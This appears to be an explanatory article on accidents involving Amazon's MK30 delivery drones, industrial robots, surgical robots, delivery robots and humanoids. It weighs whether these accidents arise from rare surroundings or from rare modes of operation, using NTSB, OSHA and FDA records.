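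In January 2025 Amazon paused its drone deliveries and said dust could disturb an altitude sensor. It called the danger a "highly unlikely edge-case scenario", but wrote in the same post that it had known Phoenix would be dustier than its other locations. False readings may have been rare even though the dust that could cause them was common there.

### The crane in Arizona

The next crashes happened during commercial flights. On 1 October 2025 in Tolleson, Arizona, Amazon's ground staff scanned the area for obstacles at 6:58 am and would not normally scan again until about midday. A crew raised a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49 an MK30 hit the crane's boom. The crane operator stopped work to assess the strike, and a second MK30 hit the same crane nine minutes after the first. Nobody was hurt.

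The NTSB narratives in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025) give the planned route's height as about 200 feet above the ground and the crane's as about 197 feet, which the crane's operator estimated. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the NTSB's records, lists daylight, calm wind and ten miles of visibility, so the weather did not obscure the crane.

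A drone is unlikely to meet a crane at any one point on its route, but an operator can easily foresee that there will be cranes somewhere in a metropolitan area. Amazon had anticipated them. Its description of MK30 testing, published months before the crash, included erecting a crane in the drone's flight path. It is unclear from the NTSB's narratives whether the cameras detected the crane in Tolleson, so the crash can't be counted as a failure of the learned perception system.

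The narratives give better evidence about the safeguards. When scans happen only in the morning and around midday, an obstacle put up just after the first scan can go unrecorded for about five hours. The second drone left the base more than seven minutes after the first stopped sending data, so a rule to close a route after losing a drone on it would have prevented the second collision, even if nobody knew about the crane. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

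### Cables over the garden

Overhead cables are much more common than cranes. In November 2025 an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a customer's garden. Amazon had launched its service there 13 days earlier, according to DroneXL (2026). The drone made a controlled emergency landing, and the NTSB did not investigate.

A year later, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable while leaving a garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and lost a propeller. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* reports that the drone crashed onto a neighbour's garage. The customer had noticed before the impact that it was under a wire.

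Amazon had described wire detection as one of the hardest problems in low-altitude flight, but claimed before the MK30 entered service that its drones could recognise and avoid wires when entering and leaving a garden. Both cable strikes happened on the way out. Amazon says incidents are "extremely rare", which may be true per flight.

| MK30 event | Surroundings | Mode of operation | Was the condition foreseeable? |
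|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024: two drones collide | Test range | Simulated motor failure | Yes |
| December 2024: two drones lose power | Rain disputed | Tests of new software | Yes |
| February 2025: drone hits a cart | Another drone above and a cart below | Test of emergency landing | Yes, Amazon staged it |
| October 2025: two drones hit a crane | Newly raised crane, rare at that spot | Commercial flights | Yes |
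| November 2025 and November 2026: cable strikes | Overhead cable, common | Leaving after a delivery | Yes |
| February 2026: drone hits an apartment building | Building, common | Not established | Yes, but the cause is unknown |

The September 2024 collision resulted from operator error, according to DroneDJ. The February 2025 crash is closer to a corner case in the strict sense. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) says an Amazon employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30, which descended to avoid it and struck a cart that staff had placed below. The MK30 reached the ground, rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reports only that Amazon was investigating the crash in Richardson, Texas.

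Most of the earlier events involved rare modes because Amazon was still testing. Common obstacles became more prominent once the drones were flying to gardens every day. Amazon reported 5,166 test flights in a post from early 2025. A fault that occurs on average once in 5,000 flights would have had about a 36% chance of not appearing in those tests. By November 2026, Amazon's drones were making nearly 6,000 flights a day, so the same fault would appear more than once a day on average. The list is too short to calculate a crash rate for any condition, and it covers only one company's drone. That drone's predecessor, the MK27-2, crashed for an ordinary reason after staff fitted an insufficiently charged battery, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993*.

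### Factory robots and the people who service them

To program a conventional industrial robot, an operator uses a handheld control to move it slowly through a task, and the robot then repeats the recorded movements. Engineers call this "teaching", but the robot doesn't learn from data or generalise from examples as a neural network does. Some newer robots use trained vision to find parts, but the studies behind the best-known claim about robot accidents are too old to cover them.

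That claim comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator. Citing studies from Sweden and Japan, OSHA writes that "many robot accidents do not occur under normal operating conditions". These accidents happen during programming, adjustment, testing, cleaning, inspection and repair, when a worker may be within the robot's reach while its moving parts still have power. OSHA's guideline refers to a 1986 safety standard as current, so the studies are about 40 years old. "Many" could also mean 30% of accidents or 80%.

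OSHA's *Robotics* cites a typical case from 1984, in which a worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance and the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. A more recent OSHA presentation describes a robot that trapped an employee against a guardrail while completing an automated cycle. Both accidents could have happened without a malfunction, since a robot moving exactly as programmed can still crush someone in its way.

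Proximity to the robot could explain this pattern just as well as rarity does. Suppose maintenance, set-up and programming take up 5% of a robot's powered time and account for half its accidents. An hour in these rare modes would be 19 times as dangerous as an hour of production. But fences usually keep people away during production. If someone is within reach of the robot 80% of the time in the rare modes and 1% of the time in production, the rare modes make up about 81% of the hours within reach. Per hour within reach, they would be only about a quarter as dangerous as production, perhaps because the robot moves slowly while someone programs it.

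In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified only 41 deaths over 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these strikes happened during maintenance. Any share estimated from 41 deaths is uncertain. If 25 of them had happened during maintenance, for example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 76%.

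Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 accidents in OSHA's severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022, of which 54 involved stationary robots and 23 mobile ones. Mobile robots are a useful comparison because they often share a floor with workers during normal production. If proximity is the main danger, a larger share of their accidents than of fenced robots' accidents should happen in normal operation. To test this properly, researchers would need to know how many hours people spend near each kind of robot during normal operation and at other times.

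### Surgical robots

The robots in most surgical accident reports don't learn from data either. A surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot's instruments copy the movements inside the patient. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Homa Alemzadeh, Nancy Leveson and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports about such systems to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2013, a period with more than 1.75 million robotic procedures. The reports covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions.

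| Type of malfunction | Share of all reports |
|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient | 14.7% |
| Electricity arced from an instrument | 10.5% |
| An instrument moved or operated unintentionally | 8.6% |
| System error | 5% |
| Problem with video or imaging | 2.6% |

Broken instruments and electrical arcs are ordinary hardware faults and do not imply unusual surroundings. In about 10% of the reported events, the surgical team restarted the system, switched to a non-robotic technique or rescheduled the operation. These interruptions are rare modes of operation in which the team has to work without its usual equipment, but they followed the fault rather than causing it.

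One comparison comes close to testing whether rarer uses are more dangerous. Injuries, deaths and conversions to another technique were 2.2 times as common per procedure in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons used the robots most. This fits the rare-state view, but the less common operations are also more complex. To separate the effect of complexity, researchers would need to compare each operation with the same one done without a robot. Even at 2.2 times the rate, operations that made up 5% of the total would account for only about 10% of the reported events.

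The rate of reported deaths and injuries stayed roughly constant, averaging about 83 per 100,000 procedures. Successful test-and-fix should have lowered it, unless surgeons took on harder cases or reporting improved. The FDA's database can't show which explanation is right. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, but individual doctors and patients report voluntarily, and many incidents never reach the agency. Some reports are duplicates or leave out what happened. A death reported during robotic surgery also wasn't necessarily caused by the robot. The categories are therefore better evidence of which faults occur than of how often.

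### Delivery robots and humanoids

Pavement delivery robots usually have trained perception systems, and many new humanoids learn to walk or handle objects from simulation and human demonstrations. Both would test the machine-learning argument better than factory robots do, but their accidents are much less well documented. NHTSA's crash-reporting order applies to motor vehicles, and OSHA's severe-injury reports cover workers, so when a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, the injury may not appear in either set of reports.

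Press reports and lawsuits supply some of the missing evidence. In September 2025 a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood filmed an encounter with a Serve Robotics delivery robot that ended in a collision. Mobility scooters are common on pavements, but one video can't show whether the robot usually handles them. Two months later Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, alleged in a lawsuit that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure disputes his claims. Even if the allegation is true, the cause could have been an unfamiliar scene, a test mode or an ordinary fault.

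Public registers of robot incidents are biased toward incidents that make the news. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, an entry in one such register, relies entirely on press reports and links to no document from a regulator. The shampoo in the Michigan package probably helped that crash get news coverage, although it played no part in the collision with the cable.

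### Comparing the machines

| Machine | Does it learn from data? | Main pattern in the record | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's MK30 | Partly, in perception | Test modes at first, then mostly foreseeable obstacles | Good for some crashes, too thin for rates |
| Industrial robots | Mostly not | Rare modes in which people are close | Moderate for the pattern, weak for the share |
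| Surgical robots | Not in most reported systems | Ordinary faults in instruments | Large sample, incomplete reports |
| Delivery robots | Usually, in perception | Unknown | Too thin to say |
| Humanoids | Often | Unknown | Too thin to say |

The claim that accidents happen in rare conditions is best supported for factory robots, which mostly don't learn. The rare conditions there are modes of operation, such as maintenance, rather than unusual surroundings. Cutting the robot's power before the worker entered would have saved him in 1984, whereas training it on more examples would not have. The system view explains this better than the machine-learning argument, since maintenance often removes the main safeguard, the distance between person and machine.

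Rare modes are also easier to prepare for, because a company usually chooses when they begin. Amazon can't know when a builder will raise a crane, but it knows when it will install new software and can restrict the first flights to an empty test range. A factory manager likewise knows when a technician is about to enter a robot's fenced area.
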